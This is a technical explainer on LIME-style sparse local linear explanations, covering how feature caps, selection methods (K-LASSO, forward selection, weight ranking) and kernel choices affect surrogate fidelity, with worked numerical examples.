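# How Many Features Should a Local Linear Explanation Show? Sparsity and Fidelity in LIME-Style Surrogates

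## What is a sparse local linear explanation, and why limit its features?

A sparse local linear explanation is a short list of features, each with a weight, that approximates how a machine-learning model's output changes around one input. The model may be a neural network or a forest of several hundred decision trees, which is too complicated for anyone to read. Near a single input, though, a weighted sum may approximate its behaviour well, and a sum with only a few terms fits on a small bar chart. The best-known method for producing such lists is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016).

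*LIME*, a blog post that accompanied the method in April 2016, gives a typical example. A random forest of 500 trees classifies newsgroup posts as "atheism" or "Christianity" and gets 92.4% of its test posts right. For one post, it puts the probability of atheism at 0.57. LIME explains that prediction with six words, each with a weight. "Host" has a weight of about 0.14 and "NNTP" about 0.12, so a reader can calculate that removing both words should lower the probability to roughly 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. Deleting them does bring the forest's output close to that. Both words come from the message header, so the forest classifies this post correctly for a reason unrelated to religion, which its accuracy score doesn't show.

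If the post has 200 different words, 194 of them have a weight of zero in the explanation. The reader learns nothing about those words, although some may well have changed the forest's output slightly.

### From one prediction to six weighted words

LIME first describes the input using interpretable features, which are units a person can recognise. For text these are words, each coded 1 if present and 0 if absent, so the original post becomes a row of 200 ones. The black-box model being explained, written f, may use a different representation, such as word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words). For images the features are usually superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and a 0 means that the patch is greyed out. For tables they are typically value ranges.

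The choice of units limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no list of patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is in every patch. Units also affect how consistent LIME's explanations are across repeated runs. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compared ways of dividing document images into regions and found that this choice affected consistency more than any other setting. What a limit of six features allows therefore depends on the units chosen, and six words may hold much less than six large patches.

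LIME next makes altered copies of the text by deleting words, and runs the black-box model on each. From "I hate this movie" it makes "I hate movie", "I movie", "I hate" and so on. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes the procedure step by step. LIME randomly chooses how many words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, then picks that many words at random and deletes every occurrence of each. It makes 5,000 copies by default. The method works on any classifier because it doesn't require looking inside the model.

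Copies that resemble the original should count for more, so each gets a weight from a proximity kernel:

$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

D is a distance between the original x and the copy z, and the kernel width σ sets how fast the weight falls as D grows. The copies and their weights together make up the neighbourhood. For text, D is the cosine distance, and Mardaoui and Garreau show that it depends only on t, the share of distinct words deleted. With the software's default width, the weight is exp(−8(1 − √(1−t))²). A copy of the 200-word post gets a weight of 0.98 if it lacks 20 words, 0.50 if it lacks 100, and 0.02 if it lacks 180.

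This is only loosely "local". The average copy is missing half the post's words, and copies missing more than half still account for about 17% of the total weight, compared with 20% for copies missing a tenth or less.

The surrogate g is a linear model with one weight per interpretable feature, and LIME scores it by the weighted squared loss over the neighbourhood:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

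Here z′ is the row of ones and zeros that describes the copy z. The original post has the largest weight but is still only one row in this sum, so the surrogate may disagree with the black-box model even on that post. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) require their own method to match the model at the original input, which they call anchoring, and report that LIME systematically fails to do so.

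### The limit in the objective

Left to the loss alone, the surrogate would normally give all 200 words some weight. LIME therefore adds a second term:

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\ \ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

G is the family of permitted surrogates, ξ(x) is the explanation that comes out, and Ω(g) measures the surrogate's complexity. For a decision tree Ω could be the depth; for a linear model it could be the number of non-zero weights. Written like this, with a plus sign, the objective looks like a bargain between accuracy and brevity, in which an extra word is welcome if it reduces the loss by enough. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues chose something blunter:

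$$\Omega(g)=\infty\cdot\mathbb{1}\bigl[\lVert w_g\rVert_0>K\bigr]$$

The double bars with a subscript zero count the non-zero weights, and the indicator is 1 if that count exceeds K and 0 otherwise. The penalty is therefore zero for up to K words and infinite for any more. K is the feature budget, and a surrogate that respects it is K-sparse. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) drops the added penalty and writes the same problem as minimising the loss subject to at most k non-zero weights, which states the limit more directly.

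If K is six, the explanation leaves out a seventh word whether it would halve the remaining error or barely change it. Whoever chooses K therefore sets the tradeoff between accuracy and length before the black-box model has scored any perturbed copies of the text.

The hard limit also makes the problem difficult to solve. There are about 82 billion ways to pick six words from 200, so LIME approximates the solution. In the original paper, it chooses the words from a Lasso path, a sequence of linear models under a gradually loosening penalty, and then fits their weights by least squares.

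### Fidelity as a number

The raw loss is hard to interpret, since its size depends on how many copies there are and how much the model's output varies among them. Weighted R² puts it on a common scale:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i \pi_i\,\bigl(f(z_i)-g(z'_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i\,\bigl(f(z_i)-\bar f\bigr)^2},\qquad \bar f=\frac{\sum_i \pi_i f(z_i)}{\sum_i \pi_i}$$

The numerator is LIME's loss. The denominator is the loss from predicting the black-box model's weighted average output, f̄, for every copy. An R² of 1 means that the surrogate matches the black-box model on every copy with nonzero weight. An R² of 0 means that it does no better than predicting the average. A negative R² means that it does worse, which can happen when we score the surrogate on fresh copies.

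At an R² of 0.5, the surrogate has half the squared error of always predicting the average, but its typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is still 71% as large. At an R² of 0.9, the typical error is 32% as large.

The denominator of R² does not depend on the surrogate, so on a given neighbourhood the surrogate with the smallest loss also has the highest R². A six-word surrogate is also a seven-word surrogate with one weight set to zero, so the best achievable R² never falls as the budget grows. Its maximum is the R² of the linear surrogate fitted with all features. If that maximum is low, the model is too curved in this region for any linear explanation to fit well, however many features the explanation shows.

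A surrogate's R² depends on the neighbourhood, which changes with the kernel width. Gaudel and colleagues varied the width while explaining a random forest trained on a wine dataset. The features ranked differently at the default width of 0.75 than at 100. At 0.1 all the coefficients were zero, because the kernel put nearly all its weight on the original instance and left nothing to fit. For the two wines they plotted, the surrogate never accounted for more than about 60% of the forest's variation. In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) found that on a one-dimensional toy curve, R² fell steadily as the width grew, while repeated runs agreed better with one another. They attribute part of the problems at small widths to LIME's default ridge penalty, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero when the perturbed copies have little kernel weight. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled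 way to choose the width, and in one of their examples the coefficient of the word "came" switched from negative to positive as the width increased. Comparing a six-word explanation with a twelve-word one is therefore meaningful only if both come from the same neighbourhood.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating how faithful an explanation is and showing that estimate to the user. The *lime package*, the method's software, returns the R² with each explanation, according to its documentation. A bar chart of six words does not show the R² unless someone adds it.

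### The case for a cap

Adding features beyond six can only improve fidelity, but Ribeiro and colleagues limit the number so that people can understand the explanation. They argue that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, no one can reasonably be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can inspect every weight. They fault earlier methods for producing gradients or linear models with thousands of non-zero weights. They also say that interpretability depends on the audience. A machine-learning practitioner may be able to interpret a small Bayesian network, while a layperson may prefer a few weighted features.

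This is a good argument against showing a thousand features, but it barely helps in choosing between six, ten and twenty-five, and the LIME paper does not claim that it does. The paper suggests that K could be "as big as the user can handle" or could differ between instances, but it keeps K constant and leaves other values to future work. Its experiments use 6 in one place and 10 in others, without giving a reason for either. Gaudel and colleagues give LIME's default as 6, while the documentation gives 10 for text and tables. For images the documented default is 100,000, which is effectively no limit. A separate display function then shows five patches by default, but the surrogate may have many more non-zero weights.

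Later work has tried to use psychology to quantify readers' limits. Koriche and colleagues cite the classic finding that people hold about seven items in short-term memory, and later research that puts the limit for interacting variables at four or five. Neither figure applies directly, because readers don't need to memorize an explanation that stays on the screen, and the terms of a linear surrogate add up without interacting. The figures make a small feature budget plausible, but one can't be derived from them.

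### Short, readable, understood

Much of the writing on the subject moves from "few features" to "easy to read" to "understood" as though these were one property.

A program can check whether an explanation has few features by counting its non-zero weights, but "sparse" can describe different things. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (2024) distinguishes the sparsity of a whole model from the sparsity of a single decision, which it measures by how many features would have to move to a reference value, or back from it, before the prediction flips. LIME counts the non-zero weights in a surrogate that approximates the model. The forest in the newsgroup example may use thousands of words even when the explanation lists six, and deleting those six would not necessarily change the prediction.

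How easy an explanation is to understand depends on what its features are and who is reading it. A reader might have no trouble with twenty familiar words, but nobody could understand an explanation made of six dimensions of a word embedding, even though it is sparse.

An explanation gives understanding if the reader can then predict what the model will output (simulation) or notice that one of its predictions is wrong (error detection). A short, readable list of features can fail to make this possible. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, used LIME on a photograph that a neural network had labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. LIME gave its largest weights, 0.4 and 0.3, to two adjacent patches of the image. With every patch hidden except the one weighted 0.4, the network still gave the label a probability of 77%. Going by its weight, uncovering the second patch should have added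 about 30 percentage points, which would have taken the probability above 100%, but it added four. A reader who added up these two easily read weights would have badly mispredicted the network's output.

Researchers have often skipped this last test. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) criticizes the common practice of appealing to whether a result makes sense to a human reader, and lists the LIME paper among its examples. This is somewhat unfair to Ribeiro and colleagues, who did run experiments with people. However, they never varied the number of features shown within a task, so their experiments cannot show whether a longer or shorter list would have worked better. The best length may also differ between tasks. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affected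 people's ability to pick the more accurate model, whereas earlier work had found that people predict a model's output better when the model uses fewer features.

Capping the number of features therefore trades fidelity for usefulness to the reader. Removing a feature can only lower the best fidelity the surrogate can reach, and R² measures the drop. It is much harder to measure whether the shorter list helps readers predict outputs or catch mistakes enough to make up for that loss.

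## How do Lasso paths, forward selection and weight ranking choose the features?

With a feature budget of six, LIME still has to choose which six words to show. It chooses after running the black-box model on its 5,000 altered copies, so the choice is a regression problem on fixed data. Ribeiro and colleagues use a procedure they call K-LASSO. The official Python package also offers K-LASSO, but by default it uses either forward selection or a ranking by weight, depending on K. All three methods are heuristics, and they can return different words from the same copies.

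### Why the best list is hard to find

A word's contribution depends on which other words are on the list. If two words tend to survive in the same copies, each can account for part of the other's effect, so the second one added contributes less than it would alone. A word that lowers the model's output may not appear to do so because it usually occurs alongside words that raise it. LIME therefore can't find the best list by scoring each word separately and taking the top six. To guarantee the best list for a 200-word post, it would have to compare all 82 billion possible six-word lists.

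Without a cap on the number of features, ordinary least squares finds the best weights in one calculation. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) notes that the cap makes the problem NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the number of features. *A Risk Ratio Comparison of $l_0$ and $l_1$ Penalized Regression* (2015) describes the proof, which Natarajan published in 1995. The proof starts from the exact cover problem, which is to choose from a collection of triples of n items so that every item appears exactly once. Each item becomes a row, and each triple becomes a column with ones in the rows of its three items. The linear model must output 1 in every row. A model with only n/3 non-zero weights can do this only if its columns cover all the rows without overlapping. An algorithm that always found the sparsest model would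 therefore also solve exact cover, which computer scientists already knew to be NP-hard.

The same paper ran the Lasso and forward selection on puzzles of various sizes. Forward selection always reached the minimum of n/3 columns, and the Lasso always used more. The puzzles are artificial and don't much resemble a newsgroup post, but they show that the two shortcuts can differ in quality.

NP-hardness also concerns the worst case as problems grow, and many explanations are small enough that a program could try every possible list of features. A table with ten features has only 210 possible lists of six, and an image cut into 50 patches has about 2.1 million lists of five. Exact solvers now handle much larger cases. *A Discussion on Practical Considerations with Sparse Regression Methodologies* (2020) puts their running times within one or two orders of magnitude of the Lasso's. However, none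 of the selection options in LIME's Python package uses an exact solver.

### K-LASSO: follow a path, then refit

The Lasso replaces the count of non-zero weights with the sum of their absolute values. This makes the problem convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best:

$$\min_{w_0,\,w}\ \ \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\bigl(f(z)-w_0-w\cdot z'\bigr)^2\Bigr]+\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

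Here E_π is the kernel-weighted average over the copies, w₀ is the intercept, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Python package calls scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.lars_path*, which solves the problem in this form.

The absolute values in the penalty can make weights exactly zero. At the solution, a feature can have a non-zero weight only if its covariance with the surrogate's remaining error equals λ in size, so any feature with a smaller covariance has zero weight. If λ is very large, every weight is zero. As λ falls, features enter the model, usually one at a time, until λ = 0 gives the all-feature fit. This sequence of models is the Lasso path.

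An algorithm called least angle regression (LARS) traces the whole path without trying out values of λ. Zhou, Hooker and Wang set out its steps in *S-LIME* (2021), which shares its name with Gaudel and colleagues' method but is a different one:

1. Set all weights to zero. The residual, meaning the part of the output not yet explained, is then the output minus its average.
2. Find the feature most correlated with the residual, and move its weight gradually from zero towards its least-squares value. The correlation shrinks as the weight grows.
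3. When some other feature has become equally correlated with the residual, bring it in and move both weights together, in the direction of their joint least-squares fit, until another feature catches up.
4. Repeat. If a weight returns to zero on the way, drop that feature and recompute the direction. This last rule turns plain LARS into the Lasso path.

To take the proximity kernel into account, the software multiplies each copy's row by the square root of its weight before it starts.

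K-LASSO uses the Lasso path only to choose features. The Python version computes the whole path, then searches back from the unpenalised end until it finds a model with at most K non-zero weights. It then discards those weights and fits new ones to the chosen features.

The refit is necessary because the penalty that removes weak features also shrinks the weights of strong ones. A feature enters the path with a weight of zero, and a short list comes from early in the path, where λ is still large. *Lass-0* (2015) describes this shrinkage bias as particularly troublesome in very sparse settings, where the Lasso's prediction error can be arbitrarily worse than best-subset selection's. LIME works in such settings. Refitting corrects the weights, but it can't change which features the Lasso selected.

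### Forward selection and weight ranking

Forward selection starts with no features, fits a one-feature surrogate for each candidate, and keeps the feature with the highest weighted R². It then tries each remaining feature alongside the one already chosen, refitting both weights each time, keeps the best, and continues until it has K features. Choosing six words from 200 takes 200 + 199 + 198 + 197 + 196 + 195 = 1,185 small regressions. It never removes a word, so an early choice stays even if later additions make it redundant.

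Forward selection resembles LARS, but it fits the chosen features completely before comparing candidates for the next one. LARS moves a weight only until another feature is equally correlated with the residual, then adds that feature.

Weight ranking needs only one regression. It fits all the features together, sorts them by the absolute size of their weights and keeps the top K. The Python version uses a very small ridge penalty of 0.01 and multiplies each weight by the feature's value in the original input before sorting. This doesn't change the ranking for text, because every word in the original has the value 1, but in a table with raw numerical columns, a feature whose original value is zero falls to the bottom however large its weight. The R version's manual, *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Hvitfeldt, Pedersen and Benesty), describes ranking by absolute weight alone.

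### What the software does unless told otherwise

The default setting in the *lime package*, "auto", uses forward selection if K is six or less and weight ranking if K is seven or more. The copy of the source code on uithub does the same. K-LASSO runs only if the user selects it explicitly. Since the package uses ten features by default for tables, a user who changes nothing gets weight ranking. The documentation warns that forward selection takes a lot of computation when K is high, which probably explains the switch, but neither the documentation nor the code gives a reason for setting the threshold at six.

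The R version follows the same rule, and its manual (Hvitfeldt and colleagues, built May 2026) still lists "auto" as the default. K has no default in the R version, so users have to choose a value.

The literature often describes LIME's default differently. Zhou and colleagues write that the Lasso is "often the default solver for LIME" and use it in their own experiments, which matches the 2016 paper but not the package. A Julia port also follows the paper. JMLXAIProject's *About LIME* says that the project took up a recommendation to use the Lasso for selection and ridge regression for the surrogate. A study that reports using "LIME with default settings" and ten features probably used weight ranking, so its results shouldn't be taken as evidence about K-LASSO.

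Ribeiro and colleagues fit the final feature weights by least squares, while the Python package uses ridge regression with a penalty of 1. Visani and colleagues attributed some of LIME's problems at small kernel widths to this penalty, but it has little effect for a long text at the default width. The 5,000 copies then have a total weight of about 2,500, so the penalty shrinks the feature weights by only about 0.25%.

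For images, the default feature budget is effectively unlimited, so weight ranking keeps every patch. The display shows the five patches with the largest positive weights in that full fit, without refitting the model on those five alone. The R² that the package returns therefore measures the fidelity of the full fit, not of the five-patch explanation that the user sees.

Other libraries under the name LIME differ further:

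- Captum, a library for PyTorch models, uses a Lasso with a fixed penalty of 1.0 by default, according to its documentation. This isn't a feature budget, because the number of features that survive depends on the scale of the output. If the output is a probability, none survive: the covariance between a 0/1 feature and a number between 0 and 1 is never more than 0.25, well below the penalty. The user has to lower the penalty or explain a score with a wider range.
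- Xplique, from deel-ai, defaults to ridge regression with a penalty of 2. Ridge regression shrinks weights without setting them to zero, so this selects nothing.
- visualime has all three selectors, but its path-based one ignores the proximity weights. It also runs plain LARS without the rule for dropping features, so it doesn't follow the Lasso path exactly.

### When the choice of method doesn't matter

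If the features are uncorrelated over the neighbourhood and all have the same variance v, the three methods give the same list, and it is the best possible one. Write β_j for feature j's weight in the all-feature fit. The R² of a surrogate limited to a set S of features is then

$$R^2(S)=\frac{v\sum_{j\in S}\beta_j^2}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

Each feature contributes its own squared weight, regardless of which other features are selected. The best K features are therefore the K with the largest absolute weights, and weight ranking selects exactly these. Forward selection adds the feature with the largest remaining β² at each step, so it ends with the same set. On the Lasso path, each weight has size |β_j| − λ/v, or zero if that is negative, so features also enter in order of |β_j|. A ridge penalty shrinks all the weights by the same factor, which doesn't change their order.

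The condition also requires the features to have equal variance. If one column of a table varies ten times as much as another, a small weight on it may explain more of the output than a large weight on the other, so ranking by weight alone could put the column that explains less first.

Image explanations can come close to the uncorrelated case. For example, Captum's default sampler switches each patch on or off independently with equal probability. The kernel then adds some correlation, but very little if there are many patches. Text explanations are different because of how LIME deletes words.

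### Three words and two different lists

LIME's copies of a text vary widely in length. A copy that keeps 180 of 200 words probably contains any given word, and a copy that keeps 20 probably doesn't. Even unrelated words therefore tend to be present or absent together.

Before kernel weighting, the size of this effect is easy to calculate for a long document. The share of words that a copy keeps, p, is uniform between 0 and 1. Averaged over copies, each word is present half the time, so its presence indicator has a variance of 1/4. Given p, the words are almost independent, so the covariance between two indicators is the variance of p, which is 1/12. The correlation is therefore (1/12)/(1/4) = 1/3. For a document with d different words, the exact correlation is (d − 3)/(3(d − 1)), which is 0.33 for 200 words and 0.26 for ten.

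Suppose a black-box model gives the probability that a long film review is favourable. Only three words matter, and their effects add up, with "superb" contributing +0.30, "funny" +0.20 and "dull" −0.25. A surrogate with all three words would be perfect, but the feature budget is two.

The table gives each word's covariance with the output, in units of one indicator's variance. On this scale, the covariance of a word uncorrelated with the other words would equal its effect. For "dull", the covariance is −0.25 + (0.30 + 0.20)/3 = −0.083.

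| Word | Effect | Covariance with the output | Covariance left after fitting "superb" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | +0.30 | 0.283 | 0 |
| "funny" | +0.20 | 0.217 | 0.122 |
| "dull" | −0.25 | −0.083 | −0.178 |

"Dull" looks unimportant in the third column because copies that contain it usually also contain "superb" and "funny", whose positive effects offset most of its negative effect.

**The Lasso path** starts with "superb", which has the largest covariance. As its weight grows, its covariance with the residual falls three times as fast as that of "funny". Both covariances equal 0.183 when the weight of "superb" reaches 0.10. The covariance of "dull" is then −0.117, which is smaller in magnitude, so "funny" enters next. "Dull" enters only when the weights of "superb" and "funny" reach 0.133 and 0.033. K-LASSO with a budget of two therefore returns "superb" and "funny".

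The weights at that point give an R² of only 0.46. Refitting raises the weights to 0.2375 and 0.1375 and the R² to 0.65, so almost a third of the final fidelity here comes from the refit.

**Forward selection** also begins with "superb", which has an R² of 0.54 on its own. But it fits that word's weight completely before choosing a second word, and this reveals the value of "dull", as the last column shows. Adding "dull" raises R² to 0.78, while adding "funny" would raise it only to 0.65, so forward selection returns "superb" and "dull".

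**Weight ranking** fits all three words and recovers their effects of 0.30, 0.20 and −0.25. The two largest in absolute value are again "superb" and "dull".

The third possible pair, "funny" and "dull", has an R² of 0.50, so forward selection and weight ranking have both found the best pair. K-LASSO misses this pair because "funny" enters too early, when the weight of "superb" is 0.10. "Dull" would have overtaken "funny" once that weight passed 0.20. A reader of the K-LASSO explanation would see two words in favour of the review and none against it.

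Kernel weighting doesn't make the methods agree. The default text kernel lowers the correlation to about 0.20 in a long document, but for these three effects the methods disagree whenever the correlation is above 1/7. The Lasso path still chooses "funny", and the R² values are still 0.65 and 0.78 after rounding.

### Weight ranking has its own blind spot

It would be wrong to conclude from this example that weight ranking beats the Lasso. When every pair of words has the same correlation ρ, as in LIME's text neighbourhoods, least-squares algebra gives a simple expression for the fidelity that a list S of K words loses compared with the all-feature fit. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

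$$\sum_{j\notin S}\beta_j^2+\frac{\rho}{1+(K-1)\rho}\Bigl(\sum_{j\notin S}\beta_j\Bigr)^2$$

Both sums run over the words left out. This holds for any black-box model, because the part of its output that no linear surrogate can match is uncorrelated with all the features.

Weight ranking minimises the first sum and ignores the second, which is large when the omitted words mostly push the prediction in the same direction. If the review gains ten mildly favourable words, each with an effect of +0.02, weight ranking still picks "superb" and "dull". The omitted words, "funny" and the ten mild ones, then add up to +0.40, and the R² is 0.72. Forward selection and K-LASSO both pick "superb" and "funny" instead, so the omitted effects almost cancel (−0.25 + 0.20 = −0.05) and the R² is 0.77. At the kernel-weighted correlation of 0.20 the gap is narrower, with an R² of 0.73 for this pair and 0.71 for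 the pair chosen by weight ranking.

This becomes a practical problem with the "auto" setting, which switches from forward selection to weight ranking when the number of features goes from six to seven. The new list may share few words with the old one instead of just adding a word to it. The R² that the package delivers can therefore fall when the budget grows, even though the best achievable R² can't.

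In a deliberately bad case, a long document has seven words with an effect of −0.06 each, six with +0.055 and twenty-five with +0.01. With a budget of six, forward selection picks four of the +0.055 words and two of the −0.06 words, for an R² of 0.54. With a budget of seven, weight ranking picks the seven negative words, and R² drops to 0.01. The 31 omitted words all have positive effects, and their presence is correlated with that of the seven selected words, so the refit must attribute their effects to those seven. Each weight comes out at about −0.060 + 0.064 = +0.004, so the surrogate predicts almost the same value for every copy. With kernel weighting, R² falls from 0.48 to 0.02.

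Real documents are unlikely to be this extreme, and nothing here shows how often the switch does noticeable harm. But someone comparing a six-word explanation with a seven-word one in the Python package should set the selection method by hand, because otherwise the comparison mixes the effects of an extra word and a different algorithm.

### What the guarantees cover

Statisticians have worked out conditions under which each shortcut succeeds. For the Lasso, *Lass-0* cites work by Zhao and Yu (2006), among others, showing that it finds the right features if the correlations between features are limited enough. The usual form of this requirement is the irrepresentable condition. Let S be the set of features that truly matter, C the correlation matrix, and sign(β_S) the vector of +1s and −1s giving the directions of their effects. Then for every irrelevant feature j,

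$$\bigl|\,C_{jS}\,C_{SS}^{-1}\,\operatorname{sign}(\beta_S)\bigr|<1$$

Suppose we regress the irrelevant feature on the relevant ones, flip the sign of each coefficient whose feature has a negative effect, and add up the resulting coefficients. If the sum is at least 1 in absolute value, the irrelevant feature resembles the relevant ones closely enough that it can enter the path with them or before them.

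LIME's text neighbourhoods pass this test. When all correlations are 1/3 and the s relevant words all push the same way, the total is s/(s + 2), which is always below 1 and equals 0.75 for six words. In the film review the total is 0.2, so with enough copies the Lasso would find "superb", "funny" and "dull" before any irrelevant word.

It still chose the wrong pair. The irrepresentable condition is about recovering the complete set of features that matter, and a budget of two was too small to hold that set. LIME's budget is normally too small in the same way. A forest that uses thousands of words doesn't have exactly six relevant ones in a 200-word post, and the condition doesn't cover how to choose which six of many small and large effects to show.

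The best-known guarantee for forward selection fits the problem better, because it doesn't assume that the truth is sparse. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, compare the list that forward selection finds with the best list of the same length:

$$R^2(S_{\text{forward}})\ \ge\ \bigl(1-e^{-\gamma}\bigr)\,R^2(S_{\text{best}})$$

The number γ, called the submodularity ratio, measures how far the gain from adding several features together can exceed the sum of their separate gains. It is at least the smallest eigenvalue among the correlation matrices of all sets of 2K features. That eigenvalue is 1 if the features are uncorrelated and approaches 0 if some of them are nearly redundant.

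With equal correlations, the smallest eigenvalue is 1 − ρ. For a long text, this is 2/3 before kernel weighting and about 0.8 after it, provided there are enough copies to estimate the correlations well. Forward selection is then guaranteed to reach 49% or 55% of the best possible R², respectively. This guarantee is weak: if the best six-word surrogate had an R² of 0.80, even the 55% bound would allow forward selection to reach only 0.44. In practice, it found the best pair in both versions of the film review, and *A Discussion on Practical Considerations with Sparse Regression Methodologies* likewise describes its approximations as very good and as needing far less computation than exact solutions. In that paper's comparisons, unregularised forward selection did worse than regularised methods when data were scarce, but the difference mostly disappeared past a threshold amount of data. LIME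 can generate more data by running the black-box model on more copies.

Weight ranking has a simpler guarantee. If the model's output is a weighted sum of K features, the all-feature fit gives every other feature a weight of zero, so the ranking picks out those K features. This requires more copies than features and no exact redundancy among the features, but otherwise correlation between features doesn't matter.

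In the following example, the Lasso and forward selection choose the wrong features, but weight ranking chooses the right ones. Let the output be x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent with variance 1, and add an irrelevant feature x₃ equal to x₁ + x₂ plus noise with variance 0.5. Alone, x₃ has an R² of 0.80 and x₁ only 0.50, so forward selection starts with x₃ and can't remove it later. The best pair it can find has an R² of 0.83, although x₁ and x₂ together would give 1. The Lasso path also starts with x₃, and after scaling the features to equal variance, the total in the irrepresentable condition is 1.26, above the limit of 1. Weight ranking chooses x₁ and x₂ because the all-feature fit gives x₃ a weight of zero.

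LIME's word deletion can't create a feature like x₃ because it treats all words alike. Such a feature could appear in a table, for example one with two incomes and a rough household total, if someone replaced LIME's tabular sampler with one that preserves the correlations in the training data.

One can also check a list after finding it. *When do stepwise algorithms meet subset selection criteria?* (2007) studies conditions for doing this, whereas most of the literature requires assumptions beforehand. A cruder check is to swap one word on the list for one off it and see whether R² rises. Trying every swap for six words out of 200 takes 1,164 regressions, and in the original film review it would immediately replace "funny" with "dull" in the K-LASSO list. *Lass-0* uses local search as the basis of its method, for a version of the problem that adds a fixed penalty per feature instead of capping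 the number of features.

Since every selector works on copies that the black-box model has already scored, a user could run all three and keep the list with the highest R². That would have found the best pair in both versions of the film review, and it adds about a second of computing for a 200-word post. The Python package instead picks the method from the value of K alone.

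## How much local accuracy does a feature cap cost?

Even the best six-word surrogate usually matches the black-box model less closely than one that uses all 200 words. The loss varies by input and is sometimes close to zero. A poor fit may also have little to do with the cap. A six-word surrogate with an R² of 0.5 might improve with more words, or it might already be close to the best fit that any weighted sum of words can achieve.

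### Curvature and omission

Let g_all be the all-feature fit and g_K the surrogate with at most K features, both fitted by least squares on the same neighbourhood. The short surrogate's error then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[(f-g_K)^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[(f-g_{\text{all}})^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[(g_{\text{all}}-g_K)^2\bigr]$$

The first term on the right, the curvature error, is the error that remains with every feature included. It comes from bends in the model's response and from interactions between features. The second term, the omission error, is the gap between the long surrogate and the short one.

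The two parts add up exactly because of how least squares works. Expanding the square on the left also produces a cross term, the average of (f − g_all)(g_all − g_K). But a least-squares fit leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with every feature, and g_all − g_K is itself just a weighted sum of features plus a constant. The cross term is therefore zero. Dividing everything by the variance of the model's output gives the same split in terms of R²:

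$$1-R^2_K=\bigl(1-R^2_{\text{all}}\bigr)+\bigl(R^2_{\text{all}}-R^2_K\bigr)$$

For the surrogate with an R² of 0.5, the accuracy lost to the cap depends on the R² of the all-feature fit. If that is 0.55, showing all 200 words would raise R² by only 0.05. If it is 0.95, the cap accounts for nine-tenths of the surrogate's error.

A larger K reduces only the omission error. For curvature, Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, recommends dividing numerical inputs into ranges, adding interaction terms by hand, or using a different local model, such as a decision tree. In the dog photograph that Sokol and Flach explained, either of two patches could largely substitute for the other, and adding more patches to the list would not have fixed that.

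### What the largest weights keep

When the features are independent over the neighbourhood and have equal variance, each contributes to R² in proportion to its squared weight in the all-feature fit, as in the comparison of selection methods above. If β₍₁₎ is the largest weight in absolute size, β₍₂₎ the next largest, and so on up to d features, then keeping the K largest gives

$$R^2_K=R^2_{\text{all}}\times\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\beta_{(j)}^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_{(j)}^2}$$

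The cap multiplies the all-feature R² by the share of squared weight that the K largest weights hold.

Suppose an input has six features with weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their squares are 0.16, 0.04, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.27. The three largest account for 0.24 of that, so a three-feature explanation keeps 0.24/0.27, or 89%, of the all-feature R². If another input has twenty features with equal weights, each accounts for a twentieth of the total squared weight, so a five-feature explanation keeps 25%.

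| Features shown (K) | Share of R² kept, weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Share of R² kept, twenty equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 5% |
| 2 | 74% | 10% |
| 3 | 89% | 15% |
| 5 | 96% | 25% |
| 6 | 100% | 30% |
| 10 | 100% | 50% |
| 18 | 100% | 90% |

With K fixed at five, the same software would account for nearly all of one prediction and a quarter of the other, and it would show both explanations as five-bar charts.

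A feature cap loses the most accuracy when all the weights are equal. Of d features, the K with the largest squared weights always hold at least K/d of the total squared weight, so six features out of ten keep at least 60% of the all-feature R², whatever the model. For six words out of 200, the guaranteed minimum is only 3%. A short explanation of a long input can therefore keep most of the R² only if a few features hold most of the squared weight, which nobody can know before fitting the surrogate.

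Squaring also makes the loss from dropping small weights look smaller than it may seem to a reader. In the six-feature example, the three features with weights of 0.1 hold 27% of the total weight but only 11% of the squared weight. Dropping them also causes a larger error at the original input than in the average copy. If each feature is present in half the copies, the short surrogate's intercept includes half of their combined effect of 0.3. All three are present in the original, so the surrogate's value there is too low by the other half, 0.15, which is more than any one of the omitted weights.

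### When the features are correlated

The formula doesn't hold in LIME's text neighbourhoods, because words tend to be kept or removed together. This correlation can greatly reduce the accuracy lost to a cap. At a correlation of 0.20, roughly what the default kernel produces in a long document, five words keep 67% of the all-feature R² instead of 25% if the twenty equal weights all have the same sign.

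This extra fidelity comes from the five words acting as proxies for the fifteen missing ones. After the refit, each has a weight 2.7 times its own effect. The surrogate predicts the model's output on LIME's altered copies fairly well, but deleting just one of the five words would change the output much less than its weight implies.

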